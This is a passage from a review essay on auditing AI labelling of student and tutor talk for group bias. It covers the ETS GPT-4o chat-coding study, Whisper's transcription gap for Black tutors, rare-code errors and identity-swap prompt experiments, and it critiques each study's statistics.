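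*Automated Coding of Communication Data Using ChatGPT*, by Jiangang Hao and three co-workers at the testing organisation ETS, adapts the subgroup part of this framework to chat. The *Journal of Educational Measurement* published it in summer 2026 as *Automated Coding of Communication Data Using LLM*. For essays, Williamson and colleagues compare groups in four ways: by the standardised difference between average machine and human scores, by the strength of the association between the two, by the reliability of the machine scores, and by how well those scores predict a second human rating or an outside measure. The difference in averages can't carry over, because categories have no average. The ETS researchers turned the other three into checks on individual chat turns:

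- Is the model equally likely to agree with the expert human coder whichever group the writer belongs to?
- Within each group, does the model agree with the expert as well as a second human coder does?
- Does the model's agreement with the second coder follow the same pattern across groups as the expert's does?

Cohen's kappa answers the question about reliability within each group. For the other two checks, the researchers used a mixed-effects logistic regression. Let Y = 1 if two coders gave a turn the same code and Y = 0 if they didn't. The model is

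logit P(Y = 1) = β₀ + β₁·group + β₂·task + β₃·(group × task) + u + v

where the logit of a probability p is ln(p / (1 − p)). The terms u and v are adjustments for the individual writer and the team, which account for the clustering of turns. β₁ is the gap between groups in the task that serves as the baseline, and β₃ is the change in that gap in another task.

The method resembles a test for differential item functioning, which publishers use to find unfair exam questions. A question functions differently if people of equal ability from two groups have different chances of answering it correctly. In the ETS version, the chat turn replaces the question, and agreement between coders replaces the correct answer.

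A publisher compares people of equal ability, but the ETS regression doesn't compare people who wrote similar things. If one group sends more greetings, which are easy to code, it will have higher agreement even if the model handles every greeting in the same way. A group difference, or the lack of one, therefore reflects both how the model treats the group and what the group wrote.

### GPT-4o on 8,479 chat turns

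The chat data came from 431 people whom ETS recruited on Prolific, a website where researchers pay people to take part in studies, and not from classrooms. Teams of four chatted by text for about 40 minutes per task. In one task they planned a fundraising event, and each option was worth a different amount to each member, so they had to negotiate. In another they chose an apartment, but each member saw only some of the features. In the third they worked out a code that matched letters to numbers. The three tasks produced 8,479 turns.

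Two trained people assigned every turn one of five codes: maintaining communication, staying on task, eliciting information, sharing information, and acknowledging. For each task, one of them was the expert and supplied the reference labels. The May 2024 version of GPT-4o received the five definitions with about ten examples of each. The researchers set it to always choose the most probable next word, which keeps repeated runs nearly identical.

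The finding of no significant gender difference is convincing. Across all tasks, the kappa between GPT-4o and the expert was 0.654 for men and 0.685 for women, and the kappa between the two human coders was 0.647 and 0.679. In the regression without the task terms, the chance of agreement was 77% for a typical man's turns and 78% for a typical woman's. The standard error is compatible with a gap of anywhere from about one percentage point in men's favour to three in women's, so a large difference is very unlikely in this population.

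There is less evidence on race, because 298 of the participants were White, 35 Black, 36 Hispanic and 32 Asian. In the model without the task terms, no racial or ethnic group differed significantly from White participants. Estimated agreement was 78% for White and 77% for Black participants, but the data are compatible with agreement for Black participants being anywhere from about five points lower to three points higher. Estimated agreement varied much more between teams, from about 71% in a team one standard deviation below the average to 83% in a team one standard deviation above it.

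The standard errors may be slightly too small. The regression for gender lists 538 people, more than the 431 who took part, presumably because it counts someone who did two tasks as two people.

The check against the second human coder also found no significant group differences.

### The dispute over the negotiation task

The exceptions came from the negotiation task, which was hard for everyone to code. The two human coders reached a kappa of about 0.5 there and above 0.7 in the other tasks. Negotiators often ask, answer and propose at once, and the codes don't separate these acts well. The prompt listed "How about ..." as an example of eliciting information, but "can't do afternoons, how about evenings?" as an example of acknowledging, because the latter offers a compromise.

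| Kappa | White | Black | Hispanic | Asian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Negotiation, two humans | 0.488 | 0.466 | 0.405 | 0.634 |
| Negotiation, GPT-4o and expert | 0.605 | 0.435 | 0.572 | 0.476 |
| Negotiation, number of turns | 1,795 | 253 | 106 | 176 |
| All tasks, two humans | 0.653 | 0.652 | 0.667 | 0.746 |
| All tasks, GPT-4o and expert | 0.678 | 0.613 | 0.685 | 0.664 |
| All tasks, number of turns | 6,002 | 662 | 657 | 674 |

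In the regression for GPT-4o, the gap between Black and White participants changed significantly between the baseline task and the negotiation (p = 0.019), to the disadvantage of Black participants. The same regression for the two human coders showed no significant change. The ETS researchers don't regard the GPT-4o result as bias. GPT-4o agreed with the expert on Black participants' turns about as well as the second human coder did (0.435 against 0.466), but did much better than the second coder on White participants' turns (0.605 against 0.488). In their view, the disparity appeared because agreement on White participants' turns rose above the human level, while agreement on Black participants' turns stayed where it should be.

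A critic can reply that these labels are less reliable for Black speakers than for White speakers. The gap in kappa between White and Black participants was 0.02 with two human coders and 0.17 when GPT-4o replaced the second coder. Neither group's labels got significantly worse, but only those for White participants improved.

The study's regressions suggest that Black participants' messages were not harder to code, which weakens the case for the ETS reading. Their coefficients give the following chances of agreement on a negotiation turn by a typical participant in a typical team.

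| Who agrees | White | Black |
|---|---|---|
| The two human coders | 64% | 69% |
| GPT-4o and the expert | 71% | 62% |
| GPT-4o and the second coder | 65% | 59% |

The human coders agreed with each other somewhat more often on Black participants' turns than on White participants' turns, although that difference could be chance. GPT-4o agreed with each human coder more often on White participants' turns. The kappas don't show this reversal because they also depend on how a group's turns are spread over the codes. Human–human agreement was not an upper limit in this task, since GPT-4o agreed with the human coders more than they agreed with each other for White participants and, less certainly, for Hispanic participants. A kappa near 0.47 is therefore weak evidence that the labels for Black participants are good enough.

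The ETS researchers suggest that the high White figure may be due to chance, that White participants' messages may have fit the coding criteria more directly, or that their style may have been closer to the text on which OpenAI trained the model. If the last explanation is right, the rise in the baseline is itself an example of the bias the audit was meant to detect.

The two sides can accept the same results and still disagree because they make different comparisons. One compares the model with the human coder it would replace, within each group, while the other compares the labels across groups. The results for Asian participants show that neither comparison is always more lenient. Over all tasks, GPT-4o's kappa for Asian participants was 0.664, almost the same as for White participants, so comparing across groups reveals no problem. But the two human coders had reached a kappa of 0.746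 for Asian participants, so replacing the second coder with GPT-4o would make those labels less reliable.

In the negotiation, the kappa for Asian participants fell from 0.634 to 0.476 (p = 0.020). The ETS researchers attribute this to limited statistical power in a small sample. Low power doesn't explain a significant difference, because it makes real differences harder to detect, though a small sample can produce a large difference by chance. The text reports p-values above 0.4 for all the other interactions between race and task, but the appendix gives 0.12 for Asian participants in the negotiation.

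The standard for judging a language model's labels should depend on how they will be used. A research team choosing between a second coder and a language model needs to know how the model compares with a human. A school or testing company that compares students with each other needs labels that are equally reliable across groups, and it gains little from knowing that human coders would have been no better for some groups.

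Chance could explain much of this. Participants averaged about 15 turns per task, so the 253 negotiation turns from Black participants would have come from about 16 people. None of the study's 24 p-values for the difference between human–AI and human–human kappa would remain significant after the Benjamini–Hochberg correction, including the one for the rise in the White baseline (p = 0.013). The evidence for the ETS explanation of the Black–White gap is therefore about as weak as the evidence for the gap itself.

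A larger sample would also let an auditor see which codes the model confuses. The ETS researchers left out this analysis because the data became too sparse within subgroups. Sparsity is a problem in the negotiation, where a code that covers a tenth of the turns would have about 25 cases from Black participants, but it is less of a problem in the pooled data. A code that covers a fifth of the 662 pooled turns from Black participants has about 130 cases, enough to estimate a true-positive rate of 0.80 to within about seven percentage points, without accounting for clustering. Without such an analysis, nobody can tell whether the model counted Black participants' offers of compromise as questions, small talk or something else.

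The researchers are cautious about their conclusions. They studied one model, a fairly simple coding scheme and a few thousand turns, and they note that small differences in the codes could grow once someone adds the codes up into a score for each person. They also argue that GPT-4o gives a meaningful lower bound for the performance of newer models. That may hold for accuracy, but it doesn't follow that newer models will have gaps between groups no wider than GPT-4o's. In the negotiation, GPT-4o matched the expert better than the second coder did for most of the participants, but its gap between Black and White participants was wider.

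### Students from different school contexts

Crowd workers may write differently from students. *Toward Fair and Scalable Assessment of Socially Shared Regulation of Learning* (Jiang, Song, Hao and colleagues, 2026) used 5,830 chat turns that students typed while solving a science task together. The codes described how a team manages its own learning, for instance by planning, sharing information or dealing with frustration. GPT-4o and GPT-5 agreed with human coders almost as closely as the human coders agreed with each other, and prompts that gave more context worked better than general ones. The models performed about equally well for students from underserved schools and for other students.

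This evidence is more relevant to a school than the ETS study. But school context is a coarse category, so a model could do equally well in both kinds of school and still do worse for English learners within each.

Jiang and colleagues also found that teams from the underserved context shared more information, while the other teams did more planning and more regulating of emotions. This makes equal overall performance harder to interpret. For example, if information sharing is easier to code than planning, and the two make up 70% and 30% of one group's turns but 30% and 70% of the other's, then equal overall accuracy would mean that at least one of these categories is coded less accurately for the first group.

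| Model's agreement with the human coder | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Turns that share information | 78% | 90% |
| Planning turns | 48% | 60% |
| Share of turns that are planning | 30% | 70% |
| All turns | 69% | 69% |

The model is 12 points worse for group A on both kinds of turn, but the overall figures are identical because group A writes more of the easy kind. Conversely, if agreement were 90% on information sharing and 60% on planning in both groups, overall agreement would be 81% for group A and 69% for group B. An audit that checked only overall agreement would then report a bias against group B.

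An auditor can separate the two effects by computing agreement within each code, then averaging across codes with the same weights for both groups. With the two codes weighted equally, agreement for the groups in the table is 63% and 75%, showing the 12-point gap. The unweighted figures for all turns are still worth reporting because they describe the labels users will get.

### Errors that lean in one direction

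A model can also agree with human coders equally often for two groups and still make errors that push the groups' results apart. In *Decoding Student Dialogue*, Cao, Hao and Yu (2026) looked for such errors in newer models, GPT-5.2 and Gemini-3. (This is Zhanxin Hao, not the Hao at ETS.) They coded school and university students' dialogue from several subjects on cognitive, metacognitive, affective and behavioural dimensions. They tried three kinds of prompt, including one in which several copies of the model discussed the label. The discussion prompt was the most accurate, but not by a statistically significant margin.

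The models were much more accurate on school dialogue than on university dialogue, best on the affective dimension and worst on the cognitive one. Their errors often had a consistent direction:

- Gemini-3 read students' feelings as more positive than the human coders did, in every subject.
- The models rated students' thinking too low in mathematics and too high in psychology.
- Both models were more likely to overestimate than to underestimate metacognition, which is thinking about one's own thinking.

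On the behavioural dimension, the models often confused questions, negotiation and statements.

Cao and colleagues compared subjects and levels of education, not groups of students, but their results matter for any comparison between groups that take different subjects. Suppose 30% of turns show higher-order thinking in both mathematics and psychology, for each of two groups of students. The model applies that label to 20% of mathematics turns and 40% of psychology turns. If one group has 80% of its turns in mathematics and the rest in psychology, and the other group has the reverse, the model will apply the label to 24% of the first group's turns and 36% of the second's. This difference comes entirely from the subjects, and it would be just as large if the model had no information about the speakers.

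An audit of each subject separately would find no difference between the groups, and a developer could fairly say that the model doesn't discriminate. But a head of school looking at the pooled dashboard would see one group apparently thinking harder than the other. Labels from different subjects shouldn't be combined into one total unless someone has measured and corrected the model's bias in each subject. A different problem arises if Gemini-3 mistakes frustration for contentment, because its labels will then hide the most frustration in the group that is frustrated most often.

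### Rare codes and trained classifiers

*When LLMs Fall Short in Deductive Coding* (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2025) compared large language models with versions of BERT, a much smaller language model that researchers train further on labelled examples. The data were 77,420 turns of Chinese chat in which 210 medical students took the history of a simulated patient. The coding scheme had 12 codes. More than half of the turns were routine questions, and eight codes made up less than 3% each. Several of these eight describe the clinical reasoning that teachers most want to see, such as asking a question to test a hypothesis about the cause of the patient's pain.

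| Kappa with human coders | BERT | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Routine question | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Question about a symptom's characteristics | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Question that tests a hypothesis about the cause | 0.56 | 0.15 |
| Follow-up on significant information | 0.51 | 0.35 |
| Checking what the patient said | 0.00 | 0.25 |
| Repeating an earlier question | 0.00 | 0.13 |

BERT was far better on the common codes and on some of the rare ones, but both kinds of model failed on the rarest. When the researchers gave rare examples more weight in BERT's training, its kappa rose to 0.38 for checking and 0.27 for repeated questions. The comparison gave BERT an advantage because it was trained on labelled turns from the same course, whereas the language models had only definitions. Newer language models may also do better than GPT-4o.

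When GPT-4o and its smaller version mislabelled a question that tested a hypothesis, they mostly called it a routine question or a question about symptoms. For example, "Does the pain get worse when climbing stairs?" sounds like an ordinary question about a symptom, and a coder has to know some medicine to see the reasoning behind it. Measures of text similarity confirmed that the codes were close together. But rarity and similarity don't fully explain the errors. In a second dataset, of English chat about essays, the most frequent type of question was a request for a judgement, and no language model exceeded a kappa of 0.44 on it.

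Li and colleagues also asked the models a yes-or-no question for each of 12 codes about each of 500 turns. About 60% of the answers were "no". They interpret this as a possible bias towards "no", but the counts suggest a bias towards "yes". If each turn has one correct code, 5,500 of the 6,000 answers (92%) should have been "no". The models answered "yes" roughly 2,400 times when at most 500 of those answers could be right, so at least about 1,900 (79%) were false positives.

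The study didn't compare groups of medical students, but the confusions would affect groups unequally if the groups reason differently. If students who have already worked as nurses ask more questions that test a hypothesis, for example, the model would file most of these under routine or symptom questions, and a report on the course would miss more of their reasoning than of other students'. An audit of overall agreement might not reveal this, because such questions are a small share of every student's turns. With a kappa of 0.15, the label is also too unreliable for a school to use in comparing groups, even if the errors turned out to be equal.

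Human review solves only part of this problem. Li and colleagues had a trained BERT model code 500 new turns and sent a turn to an expert if the model was less than 60% confident or had chosen a rare code. The expert, who saw suggestions from GPT-4o, took about 45 minutes to review 44 turns. Overall kappa rose from 0.62 to 0.66, and kappa for vague questions, of which there were five, rose from 0.55 to 0.75. Codes with only a few real cases didn't improve. If the model confidently gives a rare kind of remark a common code, the turn meets neither condition and no person reviews it. To find these errors for a group whose best contributions are remarks of that kind, an auditor would have to send the expert a random sample of the turns the model coded confidently.

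## Controlled comparisons: the same words with a different transcript or speaker

When two groups of students write different things, a gap in agreement can come from the model or from the messages, and the chat data in the last section couldn't fully separate the two. A controlled comparison keeps the student's words the same and changes one other thing, so if the label changes, the words can't be the reason. For example, a researcher might label the same remark from a human transcript and then from a machine transcript, or with one student's name attached and then with another's.

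### Human and machine transcripts of the same tutors

The most thorough comparison of transcripts uses tutors' speech rather than students'. For *It feels like we're not meeting the criteria*, Ezema, Chandler and colleagues (2025) worked with a non-profit that tutors ninth-graders in mathematics in low-income American schools. Two to five students sit together in a classroom while the tutor, usually a recent college graduate, talks to them over a video link. Whisper, OpenAI's open speech recogniser, transcribes the tutor's speech. A classifier then sorts each utterance into one of six talk moves or "none", and a coach sees the totals.

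A raw comparison of Black and white tutors could mislead if, for example, one group recorded in noisier rooms, so Ezema and colleagues used propensity-score matching. They fitted a logistic regression that predicted the speaker's race from personal pronouns, graduation year (a stand-in for age), utterance length and the signal-to-noise ratio of the audio. Then they paired utterances from the two groups that had almost the same predicted probability. This gave them 6,286 utterances from 18 Black tutors and the same number from 16 white tutors, about 12 hours of speech.

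The word error rate, the usual measure of a transcript's accuracy, is the number of substituted, deleted and inserted words divided by the number of words the person said. Whisper's word error rate was 0.48 for Black tutors and 0.39 for white tutors. The rate has no upper limit, and Whisper sometimes inflates it by repeating a phrase over and over. If it transcribes "add two here" correctly but adds 12 extra words, the word error rate is 12/3 = 4. Ezema and colleagues therefore tested the gap with the match error rate, which adds the inserted words to the denominator and so can't exceed 1. In the example it is 12/15 = 0.8. The match error rate was 0.31 for Black tutors and 0.24 for white tutors, a significant difference (p = 0.009). Whisper dropped and replaced more of the Black tutors' words. It also inserted more words into their transcripts, but that difference could be due to chance.

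### Sound or word choice

Whisper might transcribe the Black tutors less accurately because their voices sounded different from those in its training data, or because they used words and phrases that were rarer there. To separate these explanations, the researchers searched the human transcripts for phrases of two to nine words that both a Black and a white tutor had said. They found 3,042 pairs in which the speakers also had the same pronouns and were similar in age, and the recordings had similar background noise. Whisper uses the surrounding words to help transcribe unclear ones, so they cut each phrase out of the recording and transcribed the clip alone.

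The match error rate for these clips was 0.46 for Black tutors and 0.41 for white tutors (p = 0.038). Both rates are higher than before because a clip offers no context. The 0.05 gap on identical phrases is most of the 0.07 gap on whole utterances, so sound seems to matter more than wording. Whisper dropped more of Black tutors' words than white tutors', and the difference came almost entirely from tutors who use "he". Among them, it dropped 21% of Black tutors' words and 15% of white tutors', compared with 19% and 18% among tutors who use "she".

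Two further checks also suggest that word choice isn't the explanation. In the human transcripts, 87% of Black tutors' words and 88% of white tutors' words were ones that Whisper had produced somewhere in the data. Perplexity, a measure of how poorly a language model predicts a text, was lower for the Black tutors' transcripts (981 against 1,125), so their language was, if anything, more predictable. But Whisper has no separate language model to test, so the researchers had to use GPT-2 instead, and they didn't measure how much the tutors used African American English. College graduates teaching mathematics may well use less of it than students talking among themselves, so word choice could matter more for students.

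"Sound" here also includes audio quality, not just the voice. The tutors worked remotely, and a cheap microphone or poor connection can distort speech without lowering the signal-to-noise ratio much. Matching on noise reduces this problem but can't rule it out.

### From transcripts to talk moves

Ezema and colleagues ran 7,292 utterances from 13 Black and 13 white tutors through the same classifier twice, once as a human had transcribed them and once as Whisper had. The utterances came from the part of the data that expert coders had labelled from the human transcripts, with a kappa above 0.8. The classifier was RoBERTa, a small language model trained on labelled lessons. Its input was a single utterance, with no information about the speaker.

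| | White tutors | Black tutors |
|---|---|---|
| F1, human transcript | 0.64 | 0.66 |
| F1, Whisper transcript | 0.54 | 0.51 |
| Utterances with a talk move, expert coders | 23.3% | 27.1% |
| Same, classifier on human transcript | 22.2% | 25.5% |
| Same, classifier on Whisper transcript | 19.8% | 20.2% |

With human transcripts, the classifier counted about 5% fewer talk moves than the experts for white tutors and 6% fewer for Black tutors. With Whisper transcripts, it counted 15% fewer for white tutors and 25% fewer for Black tutors. The Black tutors' lead shrank from 3.8 percentage points to 0.4, so a coach looking at the totals would have thought the two groups were equally good at this kind of talk.

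The errors probably lean towards undercounting because a missing word tends to turn a talk move into an ordinary remark. For example, "Why could I argue that the slope should be increasing?" presses a student for reasoning. If the recogniser drops the first five words, only a plain statement about the slope remains.

The statistical evidence for the last step is weaker than it looks in the table. In separate regressions, the odds of a wrong label were 1.50 times as high for Black tutors with Whisper transcripts (p = 0.013) and 1.31 times as high with human transcripts (p = 0.170). The second figure differs in direction from F1 because F1 here gives all seven categories equal weight, even rare ones, while the odds count every utterance equally. Ezema and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the transcripts, but they report no test of whether 1.50 and 1.31 differ, and one result being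 significant while the other isn't doesn't show that they do.

They also write that the Black tutors' advantage was erased, but "much reduced" would be safer, especially with only 13 tutors in each group. In the regression that allows for differences between individual tutors, the odds of a talk move were still 1.31 times as high for Black tutors with Whisper transcripts (p = 0.126), down from 1.56 with human ones. The evidence that the transcripts caused the drop comes more from the design, since the classifier, utterances and reference labels were the same in both conditions.

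Only the coaches see the feedback, and the organisation doesn't use it to evaluate tutors, which limits the harm. Ezema and colleagues still want coaches to know that the counts are less accurate for Black tutors.

### Two remedies

As a first remedy, the researchers trained the speech recogniser, Whisper, further on about 8,000 utterances from Black tutors and 8,000 from white tutors. They left out the utterances with talk-move labels, which they needed for the test. On the test set, the word error rate fell from 0.44 to 0.35 for Black tutors and from 0.32 to 0.28 for white tutors, narrowing the gap from 12 points to 7. With the new transcripts, F1 for talk moves rose from 0.51 to 0.58 for Black tutors and stayed at 0.54 for white tutors. The odds of a wrong label were still 1.39 times as high for Black tutors as for white tutors, though the difference was just short of statistical significance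 (p = 0.053).

This is a good result for a modest amount of training data, but it may not carry over fully to new tutors. The researchers excluded the labelled utterances from the training data, but not necessarily the people who spoke them, so Whisper may have been trained on some of the voices in the test. They also report the effect on accuracy but not whether the Black tutors' higher rate of talk moves, which a coach would see, reappeared.

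The second remedy trained the classifier on both the human and the Whisper version of each utterance, without changing the recogniser, to help it handle typical transcription errors. F1 on Whisper transcripts rose by 0.01 for Black tutors and fell by 0.03 for white tutors. The gap disappeared mainly because the labels got worse for white tutors, so an auditor who measured only the gap would have counted the remedy as a success.

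### Why labels of student talk can look robust

Other researchers, several from the same group in Colorado, have found that very poor transcripts affect labels less than they affect wording and meaning. In *Challenges and Feasibility of Automatic Speech Recognition for Modeling Student Collaborative Discourse*, Southwell, Pugh and colleagues recorded 30 middle-school students with table microphones as they programmed sensors in small groups. Three commercial recognisers had word error rates of 0.84 to 0.95. The researchers measured how far each automatic transcript differed from the human one in wording and meaning, and how much the labels for collaborative skills changed. A rise of one standard deviation in dropped or substituted words was associated with a rise of about one standard deviation in the differences in wording and meaning, but only about half of one in the change in labels.

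Cao, Ganesh and colleagues (2023), in *A Comparative Analysis of Automatic Speech Recognition Errors in Small Group Classroom*, tested Google's recogniser and Whisper on recordings from the same classroom project. (Jie Cao's work is separate from the 2026 study of student dialogue in the last section.) The word error rates were 0.82 and 0.85. The table gives F1 for three labels and leaves out utterances for which the recogniser returned no text.

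| | Random guessing | Human transcript | Google | Whisper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Talk is about the lesson | 0.27 | 0.49 | 0.43 | 0.43 |
| Talk is about classroom activity | 0.26 | 0.42 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| Student talk moves | 0.32 | 0.69 | 0.59 | 0.59 |

Performance fell far more on a fourth task, turning each sentence into a diagram of its exact meaning. Between 39% and 62% of the advantage over a basic system remained, compared with about 72% for talk moves. This makes sense, because a listener who catches half the words can often tell that two students are discussing the lesson without knowing what they said about it.

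These results are compatible with the tutoring study because they are averages. For student talk moves, F1 fell by 0.10, or by about 0.15 counting utterances without text. In the tutoring data, it fell by a similar amount on a different task, 0.10 for white tutors and 0.15 for Black tutors. Whether a classifier with such a loss counts as robust depends on how the labels are used. The loss may be tolerable for a rough picture of a lesson, but if it is 50% larger for one group, it distorts any comparison between groups. Neither study of students could check for such a difference, because the researchers had no demographic data on individual students.

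Southwell and colleagues found that differences between students accounted for only 1% to 3% of the variation in errors, and took this as a sign that the recognisers were stable across voices. This is weaker evidence than it appears, because the students' utterances averaged fewer than five words. Error rates vary enormously between utterances that short, so even a systematic difference between speakers makes up a small share of the total variation. Suppose that half the speakers had an error rate 0.07 higher than the other half, as in the tutoring data, and that single utterances varied with a standard deviation of 0.35. The gap would contribute 0.035² = 0.0012 to a total variance of 0.12, or 1%. The students' results could therefore include a racial gap as large as the one among tutors.

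Southwell and colleagues also compared labels only where the recogniser had returned some text. Google returned nothing for 39% of utterances, and the other two recognisers returned nothing for more than half. All three completely missed one student's question, "no do i put it in there", which was part of building shared knowledge. Short replies such as "yes" and "yeah" were often missed too. If a student speaks mostly in short turns, much of what she says can be lost before it is classified, and an audit of the remaining labels won't detect the loss.

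The software that divides speech into turns can cause a similar loss. *Dude, where's my utterance?* (Venkatesha, Bradford and Blanchard, 2025) used recordings of ten groups of three people working out the weights of blocks. It compared four versions of the same conversations, combining human or Google transcripts with human or Google division into turns. The average AUC for detecting collaborative skills was 0.744 with human work at both steps and 0.679 with Google at both. Google's division alone barely lowered the AUC (to 0.740), but it merged neighbouring turns and cut their number from 2,482 to 1,824. Turns labelled as building shared knowledge fell from 906 to 664, a loss that would affect counts of contributions per student. If one group of students talks in quicker exchanges, the software would probably merge more of that group's turns.

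### African American English and the recording objection

Research on speech recognition outside schools has found racial gaps for years. Ezema and colleagues cite average word error rates of 0.35 for Black speakers and 0.19 for white speakers in five commercial systems. The most serious objection to such comparisons is that the recordings often come from different projects. If Black speakers' interviews came from old tapes and white speakers' from a modern studio, a recogniser would do worse on the tapes whoever was speaking. Li, Cohen and Pakhomov (2024), in *Reexamining Racial Disparities in Automatic Speech Recognition Performance*, call this confounding by provenance. They attribute poor performance on a corpus of African American speech, which supplied many of these results, to differences in recording quality as well as dialect.

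Scott, Liang and colleagues (2025), in *A Sociophonetic Analysis of Racial Bias in Commercial ASR Systems*, avoided the problem by recording 16 speakers under the same conditions, all living in the Pacific Northwest of the United States and reading the same words in the sentence "write ___ today". Averaged over four commercial recognisers, the word error rate was 20% for African American speakers, 23% for Chicanx speakers, 21% for members of the Yakama, an Indigenous people, and 15% for white speakers. Neither word choice nor the recording can easily explain the gap. But the systems date from 2022, and each group had only four speakers, so one unusual voice could shift a group's average by several points. IBM's recogniser had the same error rate, 21%, for African American and white speakers.

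Another way to avoid the objection is to compare African American speakers with each other. Mojarad and Tang (2025), in *Automatic Speech Recognition of African American English*, found that two common pronunciations, "col'" for "cold" and "-in" for "-ing", raised the word error rate by a small but significant amount, about 0.02 to 0.04. In *Disentangling Phonological and Morphosyntactic Contributions to ASR Bias in African American English* (Mojarad and Tang, 2026), they tested whether features of a dialect make each other's effects worse. They ran 10,036 utterances from 223 speakers through five recognisers. The two features were the dropped final consonant, as in "col'", and the null copula, the regular omission of "is" or "are", as in "She happy".

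The null copula raised the error rate of the whole utterance more than the dropped consonant, which mainly affected the word it occurred in. When both occurred together, their effects were additive, though the data can't rule out a moderate interaction. The results for consonants are less certain because software classified them as dropped or not from the audio. Its agreement with two human annotators was low (kappa 0.29 and 0.06), as was the annotators' agreement with each other (0.18). Such labelling errors usually make an effect look smaller than it is.

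For labels that depend on the whole remark, the null copula is the greater worry. Unlike Whisper's errors on tutors, it could affect the label even if the transcript were perfect, because a classifier trained on standard English might treat "She happy" differently from "She is happy".

Better recognisers may not solve the problem. Mojarad and Tang (2026) found that larger or better-trained versions of the same recogniser made fewer errors overall but didn't consistently reduce the effect of either feature. *Connecting the Dots* (Metzger, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) tested 16 systems released between 2021 and 2025 on eight datasets. The systems were reliably good on mainstream American English, but the gap for minority accents did not reliably shrink over time. For some accents, the word error rate rose by as much as 65 percentage points from one generation of a system to the next. Updating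 the recogniser is therefore a reason to repeat an audit, as is changing the prompt or model version.

### Children's speech

Most speech recognisers are trained mainly on adult speech, and children speak less clearly, with higher and more variable voices. Southwell and Ward, in *Tackling Bias in Automatic Speech Recognition*, report that models trained on adult speech had a word error rate of 8% for adults and up to 56% for ninth-graders. Models trained on elementary school pupils had an error rate of about 9% for children of that age and 46% for ninth-graders. An adult model trained further on elementary pupils' speech still had a 41% error rate for ninth-graders. Noisier recordings, rather than age, may explain some of the ninth-graders' high error rate.

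There is little direct evidence on age and dialect together. In the 2025 study by Mojarad and Tang, the word error rate was about 0.15 higher for African American speakers under 19 than for speakers in their twenties, even though none were younger than ten. But the interviews took place in Washington, DC in 1968 and 1969, and teenagers then may have spoken quite differently from teenagers now.

If Whisper's errors differ as much between groups for students as for tutors, the effect on labels could be larger for students, because children's transcripts are worse. It could also be smaller, since transcripts that have lost most of their words can differ less between groups. Ezema and colleagues couldn't test this because they had no data on the race of the students in their recordings.

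### The same text with a different identity

The other kind of controlled comparison keeps the text the same and changes the information the model is given about the student who wrote it. This tests whether the model uses the student's identity itself, which an ordinary subgroup audit can't isolate.

*Feedback or Filtering?*, a conference paper from March 2026, tested GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-V2 on 652 short texts that adolescents had written during a psychological intervention. The models scored each text from 0 to 100 and gave a brief reason, first without any information about the writer and then with a description of the writer's race, gender identity, sexual orientation, religion and social class. The religion and social class were invented. Scores were generally higher with the description, and Gemini's rose most, by about one standard deviation (effect size 1.01). Two people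 who didn't know which condition they were reading then sorted the reasons into themes. The models mostly wrote about emotional insight when they had no description of the writer, and wrote more about grammar, structure and clarity when they had one.

In some individual cases, the models' descriptions resemble the labels that classroom software applies. In its explanations, one model praised a blunt comment as honest when it was anonymous but described it as disengaged when the writer's identity was visible. A reference to fan fiction was described as playful, then as off-topic after the prompt mentioned race and religion. These examples are suggestive, but single cases prove little because a language model can give different answers to the same prompt. The main comparison is between prompts with and without identity information, so it shows that identity affects the scores but not that any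 group gets worse ones. A personal description might raise scores simply by making the model more generous. The prompts also had no rubric, so the models could change their criteria. A detailed coding scheme would probably leave less room for this.

Zhao, Radmehr and colleagues (2026), in *EduFair-Bench*, compared student identities with each other. They tested five language models as tutors on questions in mathematics, physics and chemistry, up to 1,907 questions per model. Each tutor's prompt included one sentence about the student, such as that she was female, an immigrant, from a low-income family or not a native speaker of English. A single separate language model played the student, with the same instructions each time. A third model labelled every tutor turn on five yes-or-no points, such as whether the tutor recognised the student's mistake or gave away the answer. Zhao and colleagues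 checked this model's labels against those of three people on 180 turns and found agreement of 0.79 to 1.00, depending on the point.

To compare two identities, they took the difference in score on each question and ranked the questions by the size of that difference. The effect size is

r = (W₊ − W₋) / (W₊ + W₋)

where W₊ is the sum of the ranks of the questions on which the first identity received the better score, and W₋ the sum for the second. It is 0 if the differences balance out and 1 or −1 if they all go one way. Zhao and colleagues treat 0.10 or more as meaningful in practice.

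The largest gaps were in physics. Averaged over the five points, r for first language was 0.281 with DeepSeek-R1 and 0.206 with GPT-5-mini, and r for immigration was 0.216 with DeepSeek-R1. Gender and family income generally made less difference. The more capable models weren't fairer. For Llama 3.1, one of the smaller models, r passed 0.10 in only one of twelve combinations of subject and type of identity, but it reached 0.205 when the prompt gave only a name that signalled both gender and ethnicity.

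These averages use absolute values, so, like ABROCA, they don't show which group did better, and chance pushes them above zero. With the 150 physics questions for GPT-5-mini, r would vary around zero with a standard deviation of about 0.09 even if the tutor treated everyone alike, and its average absolute value would be about 0.075. A threshold of 0.10 isn't far above 0.075, but 0.206 is.

The student's words also aren't quite identical across the comparison. The simulated student starts from the same prompt, but its replies depend on what the tutor says, so the conversations diverge after the first turn. This is reasonable for a study of tutoring but would be a flaw in a study of labels, because the words being labelled would no longer be the same.

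Other research on names is consistent with these findings. *From Superficial Outputs to Superficial Learning* (Delikoura, Fung and Hui, 2025) reviews evidence that language models gave more confident or positive assessments when a prompt contained a man's name than when the same prompt contained a woman's.

### A stated identity is not a speaker

A developer of classroom software can fairly object that nobody prompts it with "this is an immigrant student". In practice, the classifier receives an immigrant student's words or, if she is speaking, a transcript of them. The experiments change a line in the prompt and leave out accent, dialect and choice of topic. They also reduce people to coarse categories. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that "non-native speaker" covers very different students and that names are an unreliable guide to ethnicity.

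The objection limits what a negative result can show. Ezema's classifier received single utterances without the speaker's name, so changing the name could not have changed a label. The classifier would have passed any identity test, yet it undercounted the Black tutors' talk moves by a quarter.

A positive result is harder to dismiss, because if only the stated identity changed and the labels moved consistently in one direction, the model used the identity. This matters in practice if the software gives the model such a cue. Many transcripts print the student's name before every turn, and a school could add a profile to the prompt to try to improve the labels. The simplest precaution is to replace the names with codes such as "Student 3" before labelling. Deleting the names would remove information that some labelling schemes need, since a teacher who revoices an idea often names the student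 it came from.

### Testing labels of student talk

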